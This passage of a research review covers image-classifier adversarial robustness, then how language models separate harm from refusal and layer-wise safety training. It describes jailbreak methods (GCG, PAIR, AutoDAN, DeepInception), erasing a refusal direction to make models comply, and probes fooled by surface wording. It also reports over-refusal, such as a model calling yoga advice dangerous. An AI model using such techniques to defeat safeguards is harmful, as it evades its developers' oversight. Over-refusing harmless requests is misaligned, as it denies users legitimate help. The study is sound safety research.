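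$$\|f_i - w_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y_i}\left(\|f_i - w_j\| + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|\right)$$

The first term pulls the features toward their own center. The terms in the sum push them away from the other centers and push the centers away from one another. Mustafa and colleagues first trained a ResNet-110 in the ordinary way, then attached this loss at three depths through small side branches. They also tried other placements on CIFAR-10, where stage 5 is the last hidden layer:

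| Stages with the added loss | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 74.30% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 88.75% | 10.47% |
| 5 | 91.11% | 13.56% |
| 4 and 5 | 90.63% | 20.70% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45% | 27.23% |

Taken at face value, these results strongly support supervising several layers. Robust accuracy doubled when three stages were supervised instead of one, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Supervising the first stage hurt clean accuracy, much as early classifiers did in Huang and colleagues' networks. When Mustafa and colleagues also trained on attacked images, robust accuracy reached 46.7%. They also ran an adaptive attack, aimed at both the new loss and the usual one, which lowered the earlier robust accuracy of 27.2% only to 27.1%.

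A year later, Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on the margin between the top scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth searches at random without gradients. Mustafa and colleagues' released network classified 89.16% of clean images correctly. Its reported robust accuracy was 32.32%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0.28%.

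The results of the separate attacks help explain the gap. The cross-entropy version of PGD left 8.16% of images correctly classified, so a better search with the ordinary loss was enough to remove most of the apparent robustness. The original tests used ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, which together can move a color value by at most $\epsilon$, half the width of the allowed range. AutoAttack takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and halving it when progress stalls. Switching to the margin loss lowered accuracy further, to 1.13%. The adaptive test had the right target but probably used the same weak search as the original tests.

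### How gradient masking hides a weakness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from one conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, which hides successful perturbations from the attacker's search without removing them.

One cause is an overconfident classifier. Let $z_i$ be the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability. The gradient that a cross-entropy attack follows is

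$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x\left(z_i - z_y\right)$$

and every term shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1. Suppose that there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5 points. The wrong class has a probability of 0.0067, and the gradient is small but usable. Now multiply all the scores by 30. The classifier makes exactly the same decisions and the same perturbations fool it, but the lead is 150 points and the wrong class has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-66}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's margin loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another, which cancels the scale.

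A loss that keeps pushing classes apart could plausibly inflate the scores in this way. The most extreme case in Croce and Hein's results is a defense by Pang and colleagues that pulls features toward preset, widely spaced class centers. The defended model classified 89.48% of images correctly under PGD with cross-entropy, but none when the same search used the margin loss.

Randomness is another cause. If a network adds fresh noise to each input, each step of an attack uses the gradient of a slightly different function. Attackers can compensate by averaging gradients over many draws of the noise, and AutoAttack's version for random defenses averages 20 per step.

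Researchers have also looked for signs of masking. For example, if attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access, its gradients are probably misleading. Mustafa and colleagues checked for this and two other signs, and their defense passed. It would arguably still pass, since the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack was the weakest of the four, leaving 33.91% of images correctly classified. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list of signs does not cover every case, so passing it can't establish that a defense is robust.

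### Letting the layers vote

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested whether it is harder for an attacker to fool many layers of an image network at once than to fool one. They fitted a linear probe to each layer's features in a trained ResNet-152. The network itself was frozen, so this is not intermediate supervision.

Supervising hidden layers at first seemed to make image classifiers robust to attack. When an attack changed the final classifier's prediction, most of the intermediate classifiers still gave the right answer, and the probability of the attacker's class rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on early or middle layers also mostly affected only nearby layers.

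This does not show that the layers are hard to fool together. An attack on the final output only has to fool the classifier at the last layer. A vote among layers is secure only if no allowed perturbation fools enough layers at once to change the result, and testing with perturbations chosen to fool one layer gives little evidence of that. The same caution applies to the probe that caught nearly all of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' 500-token prefills, because those prefills were ordinary harmful text that nobody had optimized to fool the probe.

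Fort and Lakshminarayanan did combine the layers and attack the result. To prevent one very confident layer from deciding the outcome, their voting rule, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest score per class. They also fed the network four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts. On CIFAR-100, the copies alone gave a robust accuracy of 25.0%, and adding the layer vote raised it to 46.3%. With three such networks combined, they reported 48% on CIFAR-100 and 72% on CIFAR-10 without training on attacked images. The best adversarially trained models at the time reached 42.67% on CIFAR-100 and 73.71% on CIFAR-10.

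These figures came from AutoAttack, including its version for defenses that use randomness. It was also encouraging that attacks allowed to make larger changes altered images in ways people could recognize, such as redrawing a pear as two apples.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, nevertheless concluded that the randomness and the voting rule were masking the gradients. The voting rule is likely to do this because each class's final score comes mainly from one layer. Which layer that is can change as the attack progresses, so a gradient step against the current layer may soon be useless. Using attacks adapted to the defense, the researchers cut robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

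Those are corrected figures. The first version of their paper reported a robust accuracy near zero, which Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. By the fourth round the perturbation had reached about 30/255, and it could grow to 160/255. The researchers behind the attack acknowledged the mistake. After they fixed it, the defense did somewhat better, but the attack still removed most of the claimed robustness.

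Fort also objected that the attack had targeted a demonstration version of the defense. In preliminary results, a stronger version that used all 54 layers kept a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack. This improves on an undefended network but is apparently far below the original claim. He further objected that some successful attacks also change what people see. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, labeled an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the fooled network had. If such cases are common, robust accuracy understates how well the network works, but two images can't show how common they are. This limit of the measure also applies to adversarially trained networks.

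The tests of both defenses overestimated robustness, but for different reasons. Mustafa and colleagues used too weak a search for adversarial inputs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the strong standard benchmark, but it was not designed to account for their voting rule. Separated classes or disagreement between layers are therefore not evidence of robustness until an attack has targeted the whole defense with a search that works on it.

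### Why adversarial training held up better

Adversarial training generates attacks against the current network at each training step and trains the network to label the attacked images correctly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, and robust accuracy came out lower than reported for all but one. The networks trained this way usually lost only a few points. Here are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

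| Training method | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Class separation at several layers | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Preset class centers | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Preset class centers and adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training and a metric-learning loss | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 62.5% | 59.53% |

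The most informative comparison is between the two versions of the defense with preset centers, although their networks differ in depth. Without adversarial training, the defense lost its robustness. With adversarial training, it did about as well as a network that used adversarial training alone. A metric-learning loss, which arranges features by their similarity, may have added around three points on top of adversarial training. A loss on the hidden features can therefore be a useful supplement, but in these results nearly all the robustness came from training on attacks.

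The likely reason is that adversarial training penalizes errors on attacked images. A separation loss on clean images controls their hidden representations, but not those of slightly altered copies. Language-model researchers have adapted adversarial training by perturbing hidden states as the model trains.

Evaluations can also overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained models. Several variants of adversarial training fell by 24 to 40 points in the same evaluation, one of them from 66.9% to 26.93%, although they kept far more robustness than models trained with separation losses alone.

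### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not changed this conclusion. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) classifies images using the middle layers of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and reports 46.1% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 4.9% for the standard output and 50.74% for adversarial training. This score is convincing evidence of robustness only if the attack targeted the middle-layer readout, because attacks on the final output are known to leave the middle layers largely intact.

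Researchers still propose classifier losses as a defense. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds a linear classifier with a binary label at every hidden layer of a system that detects network attacks. This is similar in form to putting a harmful/harmless label on each layer of a language model.

The clearest recent test is Alqithami (2026). *CÆNL* uses a loss that makes each class more compact relative to the distance between classes. Combined with a rule that adjusts its strength, the loss raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points, but in the paper's robustness tests, accuracy under AutoAttack was close to zero. Alqithami cites earlier work by Su and colleagues, who found that small perturbations break up the neat arrangement of classes in ordinary networks, while in robust networks clean and attacked images keep matching arrangements.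 The equivalent check for a language model would be whether harmful requests remain separable in the hidden states when an attacker is trying to defeat both the refusal and the probe.

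## Do language models represent harm separately from refusal?

In the chat models tested so far, harm and refusal correspond to different directions in the hidden states, and changing one direction has different effects from changing the other. The best evidence comes from interventions on a few open models. Probes alone are much weaker evidence, because some with over 98% accuracy relied on the phrasing of their training prompts. A safety loss at a middle layer could reward the same reliance on phrasing.

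### What a safety loss could attach to

If a developer trains a middle layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, at least three signals could lower the loss. The first is surface wording, such as the word "bomb" or a question style common in harmful datasets. The second is a judgment of harm, which tracks whether an answer could hurt someone, however the request is worded. The third is the decision to refuse, which is about what the model will say next.

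Alarming wording, harm and refusal nearly always occur together in ordinary training data, but a question about how to kill a frozen program uses alarming words and is harmless. A model may also answer a harmful request after a successful jailbreak, or refuse a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Researchers need cases like these to find out which signal a model or a probe is using.

### The refusal direction

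Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the tokens that follow the instruction, where the chat format leads into the reply. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they took the difference between the two means:

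$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as the topic, and keeps what differs consistently between the sets. This gives one candidate vector for every layer and position. The researchers then used separate instructions to choose the vector that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

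Adding this vector to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models answer many harmful instructions that they normally refused. Refusal in these models therefore depends on the direction and does not merely correlate with it. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes, the kind of text that GCG searches for, suppress the direction as it passes from one token position to the next.

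These results do not establish what the direction represents. The two sets of instructions differed in harmfulness, but the models also refused nearly all of one set and answered nearly all of the other. As a simplification, suppose that a hidden state equals a baseline $m$, plus a vector $u$ if the request is harmful, plus a vector $v$ if the model is about to refuse. The difference of means is then

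$$(m + u + v) - m = u + v$$

which mixes harm and refusal. To isolate $u$, one needs harmful requests that the model answers, and to isolate $v$, harmless requests that it refuses. Choosing the vector by its effect on refusals also favors $v$.

A single direction can control refusal even if other directions are also involved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper explains this using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features. Different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and other features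 affected the style of the refusal.

### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. They compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's markers. They chose these positions because a model may stop refusing a harmful request when the markers are missing, which suggests that the refusal forms at the markers.

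At each position, they found the center of the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused, and the center for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which center was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and to the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, both groups lay closer to the center that matched their actual harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the hidden states clustered by whether the model refused or answered. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, so their closeness to other harmless requests at the end of the instruction is also some evidence that the clustering there doesn't just reflect keywords.

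Clustering alone does not rule out that the model answers a harmful request because it misclassifies the request as harmless by the end of the prompt. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore computed a harm direction from the hidden states at the end of the instruction and tested the effect of changing it. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request made the models refuse, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two directions.

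Their solution was to ask the model whether the request could cause harm and tell it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. In this task, recognizing harm calls for a word that sounds like agreement, while a simple push toward refusal should produce "No". Zhao, Huang and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No intervention | Harm direction changed | Refusal direction added |
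|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

A push toward refusal cannot explain why the answer about the cake changed to "Certainly". The refusal direction led to "No" in both cases, even for the bomb, where "No" is the wrong answer, as one would expect if it promotes words of refusal whatever the request contains. The harm and refusal directions were close to perpendicular in Llama-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They still overlapped about six times as much as two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whose cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

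The experiment shows that the harm direction can affect both a model's assessment of a request and its decision to refuse. But adding a large vector can produce hidden states that rarely occur in normal use, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary refusals depend on that direction. The tests also covered only a few models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 families.

The separation helps explain some jailbreaks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harm signal remained strong for some of them. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also changed little after fine-tuning that taught the models to comply. Because of this separation, *HARC*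 trains models to link the harm and refusal directions more closely.

The token position where a developer applies a safety loss therefore matters, as well as the layer. Training a harmful/harmless classifier at the end of the prompt may mostly strengthen the refusal signal, because that signal already separates the training examples there. The same loss is more likely to act on the harm signal if it is applied at the end of the instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harm directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. So a linear classifier trained on many categories at once might learn refusal more easily than harm, although nobody has tested this with a training loss.

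### Where the signals appear across the layers

Information that separates harmful from harmless prompts is available in a model's early layers. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state at every layer, using models from five families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer and rose above 95% within a few layers. Base models gave about the same results as chat models, so the information comes from pre-training rather than safety training.

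The classifier could still tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones when they were written as jailbreaks. When it sorted prompts into jailbreak, plainly harmful and ordinary, its accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 31.3% before the first layer to 85.3% after it and 99.3% five layers later. In the larger Llama-3-70B, the corresponding figures were 31.3%, 72.2% and 97.1%.

Like Elhoushi and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues applied the output head to the middle layers to see which words the hidden states decoded into. Between about layers 16 and 24 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts produced words with negative emotion and harmless prompts produced positive words. Later layers turned these into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. The base model lacked this emotional stage and mostly produced formatting words such as "answer". On this account, safety training connects the model's existing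 distinction between harmful and harmless prompts to a response, and jailbreaks interfere with that connection.

The researchers also measured how consistently a model's middle layers decoded into the same words for different harmful prompts. Average consistency was 0.81 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, which answered 1.0% of jailbreak prompts, and 0.25 for Vicuna-7B, which answered 65.3%. Across seven models, consistency correlated at −0.81 with the success rate of jailbreaks and at −0.52 with that of plain harmful requests. Seven models are too few to establish a general relationship, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was a clear exception. It answered 48% of plain harmful requests despite having the second-highest consistency, at 0.68.

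Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identify a small group of neighboring layers in the middle of the network as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. This is compatible with the high accuracy of classifiers trained on early layers, because a classifier shows what information can be extracted from a hidden state, while the "safety layers" are the parts of the network that the model needs to make the distinction. Useful information may be present for several layers before the model uses it.

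Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained a small probe at every layer of seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote its first word, even when the model went on to comply. Under many jailbreaks, the harm signal appeared in the middle layers and then weakened or lost its influence in the later ones. The researchers call this a gap between recognition and enforcement. A detector that combined probes from a few dissimilar layers kept over 94% accuracy under adversarial attacks.

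Liu and colleagues note that their probes measure how separable the prompts are, not whether the model uses the signal. The drop in the later layers may occur because those layers suppress information about harm, or because they replace it with information about the next word in a form that the probe detects less well.

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes the end of the network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures, centered kernel alignment, equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs the same way. For OLMo2-32B, it stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 at the end. The weights also changed most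 in the top layers.

The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhao, Gong and colleagues reached 37.5% accuracy by updating only middle layers, compared with 28% when they updated layers throughout the network. Updating only the bottom or top fifth made performance worse. This offers some support for training the middle layers, but the work concerns general instruction-following and mathematics, and the loss was still computed on the model's output.

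Safety training may still change the middle layers, even though they appear stable. Centered kernel alignment compares the overall arrangement of hidden states, so a change along one direction among thousands might barely affect it, even if that direction controls refusal. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study, found that harm directions from late in pre-training already had a modest steering effect on the finished chat model, in the expected direction. Directions from any stage of post-training were much more effective. Post-training thus seems to strengthen or redirect an existing harm signal, or make later layers more sensitive to it.

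### Telling a harm representation from a cheaper cue

High accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that a model represents harm, because a shortcut could produce the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues took their harmful prompts from published benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the ordinary ones, so the two groups probably differed in style as well as harm. Accuracy was already high after a single layer, which fits this concern because one layer can do little more than combine information about nearby words and phrases.

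Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the concern on seven models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Their probes scored above 98% on new prompts from the datasets used to train the probes. But a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same kind of test, and usually above 95%. A probe could therefore have done well from the prompts' wording alone.

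They next tested the probes on new datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on one pair of harmful and harmless datasets recognized only 41.7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. A probe trained with a different harmful dataset recognized 15.2% and 7.5%. The corresponding probes on the larger Llama-3.1-70B recognized between 0.4% and 16.7%. These figures depend on a fixed decision threshold, so some of the failure may come from a poorly placed threshold rather than a complete loss of the signal.

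A more direct test keeps the form of a harmful request and removes the harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to change their form too. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes classified correctly, using AdvBench as the source:

| Model | Original harmful request | Harmless content, same form | Harmless content, new form |
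|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified most harmless requests as harmful when the requests kept the form of the originals, but made far fewer of these errors once the form changed. They also relied on individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

The problem appeared at all three depths tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes at the first, middle and last layers scored at least 97.9% on familiar data but recognized only 23.3%, 31.7% and 41.7% of the new harmful prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the middle-layer probe did best, recognizing 46.0%. Probes failed similarly on base and chat models, so safety training had not removed the shortcut. A model trained with a loss at any of these depths could therefore lower it by detecting the form of a request instead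 of its harmfulness.

The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was safe. Three models classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of harmful prompts correctly, and nearly all harmless ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize harm and that the probes fail to use this ability. That is plausible, but the researchers asked about the original prompts, not the harmless versions with the same form, so the models may have used some of the same cues as the probes.

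The researchers' further suggestion that probes inherently learn surface patterns is too strong. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' probe, which read the hidden state at an inserted assistant marker, flagged only 0.4% of XSTest. Its position and training data were different, and either could explain the better result. Training on pairs of questions with matching forms may also help. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about manufacturing illegal drugs paired with one about grilling a salmon fillet. A classifier can't use the form of the question to tell these two apart, though it could still rely on the word "drugs".

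Even a probe that passes all these tests might detect a signal that the model does not use, so a convincing experiment also has to change the signal and observe the effect. The experiment needs a task in which harm and refusal require different outputs, because otherwise a direction that only triggers "I cannot" would appear to represent harm. For a model trained with intermediate losses, the reply inversion task would show whether the losses strengthened the harm direction or the refusal direction.

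*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) deactivated neurons that are critical for reasoning and found that safety behavior remained largely unaffected. The paper concludes that current refusals rely on shallow heuristics. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but a model might also be able to recognize harm without those neurons, just as it can recognize the topic of a sentence without reasoning step by step.

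### How the training objective changes the mechanism

An output loss can change how refusal works inside the model, even without losses at the middle layers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with an explanation before each safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training that, like DPO, learns from pairs of responses.

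They measured attack success rates on WildJailbreak and on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests to which they applied several jailbreak styles. They used XSTest to measure over-refusal:

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
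| Llama, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused many more harmless requests that contained alarming words but still answered 35% to 48% of the WildJailbreak prompts, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts. Adding reasoning reduced this over-refusal in all three models, almost to zero in Gemma, but did not improve results on WildJailbreak much. Preference training gave the lowest attack success rates on WildJailbreak, but the models still refused about a third of the harmless requests.

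In every model, the refusal directions from supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning training. After supervised or preference training, the direction's size relative to the hidden states peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen. After reasoning training, it rose gradually across the network in both models. One possible reason is that a reasoning model writes an explanation before it refuses, so less of its decision may be present in the hidden states when it finishes reading the prompt. The gradual rise does not by itself show that the model represents harm at more layers.

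Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find which layers had the greatest causal effect on refusal. This technique copies hidden states from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the response changes. The effect was largest in late layers for all three training methods, but the components involved differed. In Llama, one of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, suppressed refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after supervised training, −0.20 after reasoning training and −0.15 after preference training. After reasoning training, the largest effect in Llama came from one of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

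The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective. The supervised and reasoning runs used 20,000 prompts, including 4,000 about safety, while preference training used a different set of 11,179 prompts with paired responses. Preference training's lower attack rates could partly reflect this extra safety data. Results also varied between runs, and the same preference-trained Gemma model switched from refusal to compliance on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The comparison between supervised and reasoning training is better controlled because both used the same prompts and differed mainly in the added reasoning.

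Steering tests suggest that the layers with the largest causal effect are not always the best place to intervene. In the reasoning-trained Gemma model, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where that direction was largest, lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects, which all came later, lowered the rate by only 5.8 points. In the supervised Qwen model, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues call the more effective layers "recognition layers", but they chose those layers by the size of a difference of means, which can mix harm with refusal.

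Steering also reduced the supervised Llama model's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions, from 35.5% to 16.5% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. The supervised Gemma model's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%. A loss that pushes hidden states toward refusal could therefore damage other abilities in one model and not in another, although the later layers can adapt during training, which they cannot do during steering.

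## What happens when safe answers are trained at every depth?

Adding the same preference loss at every depth of a language model did not make it safer in the one experiment that isolated this change. A more elaborate method cut the attack success rate to between 5% and 10%, but it also used safety labels and extra parameters, and the researchers built the attacks for the original model instead of the defended one. None of these experiments tested whether the training strengthened a harm representation.

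### Safety at earlier exits

*Who's Asking?* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) found that harmful content can remain in a model's hidden states even when its answer is safe, and that decoding from earlier layers can recover it. Ordinary safety training doesn't directly require answers decoded from those layers to be safe, which is the main reason to train safe answers there too.

Li and Harris found that, in models that skip layers, running more layers did not reliably reduce harmful responses. Restoring skipped layers while the model read the prompt reduced harmful responses more consistently than restoring them while it wrote the answer. Li and Harris then built SafeDepth, which adds a small network called a router to a frozen Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each token and layer, the router chooses whether to run the layer or replace it with an adapter that takes less compute.

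An unsafe answer does not reveal which of these choices caused it. Li and Harris therefore changed the choice at one layer for all prompt tokens and generated the whole answer again. If the new answer was safe, they repeated the test on single tokens at that layer. The router then learned from the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{G \in P_i} e^{S_i(G)}}{\sum_{G \in C_i} e^{S_i(G)}} + \lambda L_{\text{control}}$$

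where $C_i$ contains every change they tried for request $i$, $P_i$ contains the changes that produced a safe answer, and $S_i(G)$ is the router's score for change $G$. The control term preserves choices that already led to safe and useful answers. The successful changes could include skipping a layer that had previously run. The table compares SafeDepth with the full model and with FlexiDepth, an earlier layer-skipping method:

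| Model | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless requests, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama | 8.33% | 21.88% | 4.40% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 5.47% | 12.00% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 8.59% | 4.00% |

SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth while doing 24.5% less computation on WildJailbreak, so its safety gain did not come from extra computation. SafeDepth was still far less safe than the full model on these prompts, although the full model also refused over a fifth of the harmless prompts. The Llama layers stayed frozen, so the result shows that choosing layers well can improve safety, but it doesn't test whether training can improve the layers.

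### Editing a model according to what its inner layers decode

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, trained refusals at more than one exit. They first looked for the layers that refusals depend on by removing runs of consecutive layers and checking whether the model then answered harmful requests. For example, Llama2-7B explained how to sell organs on the black market after layers 3 to 5 were removed. In all four models they tested, the layers that refusals depended on were mostly early. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety training may have learned a shortcut that relies mostly on a few layers.

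They next applied the output head to the hidden states of prompts that had jailbroken the model. The published version of the paper scores each layer by

$$T(h_l) = \frac{v_l(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max(v_l)}$$

where $v_l$ holds the values that layer $l$ decodes for each token and $t_{\text{toxic}}$ is the token with which the model began its harmful answer. If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model went on to write "Sure", the score is $0.4/0.6 = 0.67$. Layers that averaged above 0.5 became targets. For each target layer $t$, Zhao and colleagues minimized

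$$L_{\text{edit}} = -\log P(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}, h_t)$$

which is the cross-entropy of a safe response to a harmful prompt. In Mistral-7B, the targets were layers 29, 30 and 31, while the weights that changed were in layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15. The method therefore changes early and middle layers, but all its losses are close to the output.

The preprint compares this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, on the same data. LoRA used a loss on the final output only. These are the attack success rates on Mistral-7B, where DeepInception is an attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes:

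| Training | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | 32.1% | 34.2% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Layer-specific Editing | 0% | 10.9% | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.1% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the additional exits explain the difference. But the two methods also changed different weights in different ways, and LoRA improved considerably with more data. The preprint's ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, varied which layers were edited, but not the exits. Editing only layer 4 cut PAIR's success rate to 12.3%, while editing only layer 26 left it at 78.4%. So it matters which weights change, but whether the added exits help remains untested.

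Editing layers 2 to 9 reduced PAIR's success rate further, to 5.0%, but lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, from 7.26 to 6.64. Editing the chosen set of layers instead gave a score of 7.08. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower score to oversensitivity to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as the shortcut hypothesis would predict, but they report no direct measurement of over-refusal. It is also unclear from the preprint whether they reran the attacks against the edited model or reused prompts that had worked before.

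Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, introduced Layer-AdvPatcher, which uses the decoded words only to decide where to edit. It scores layer $l$ by the average probability of agreeing with a harmful prompt:

$$S(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in A} P_l(t \mid x_j)$$

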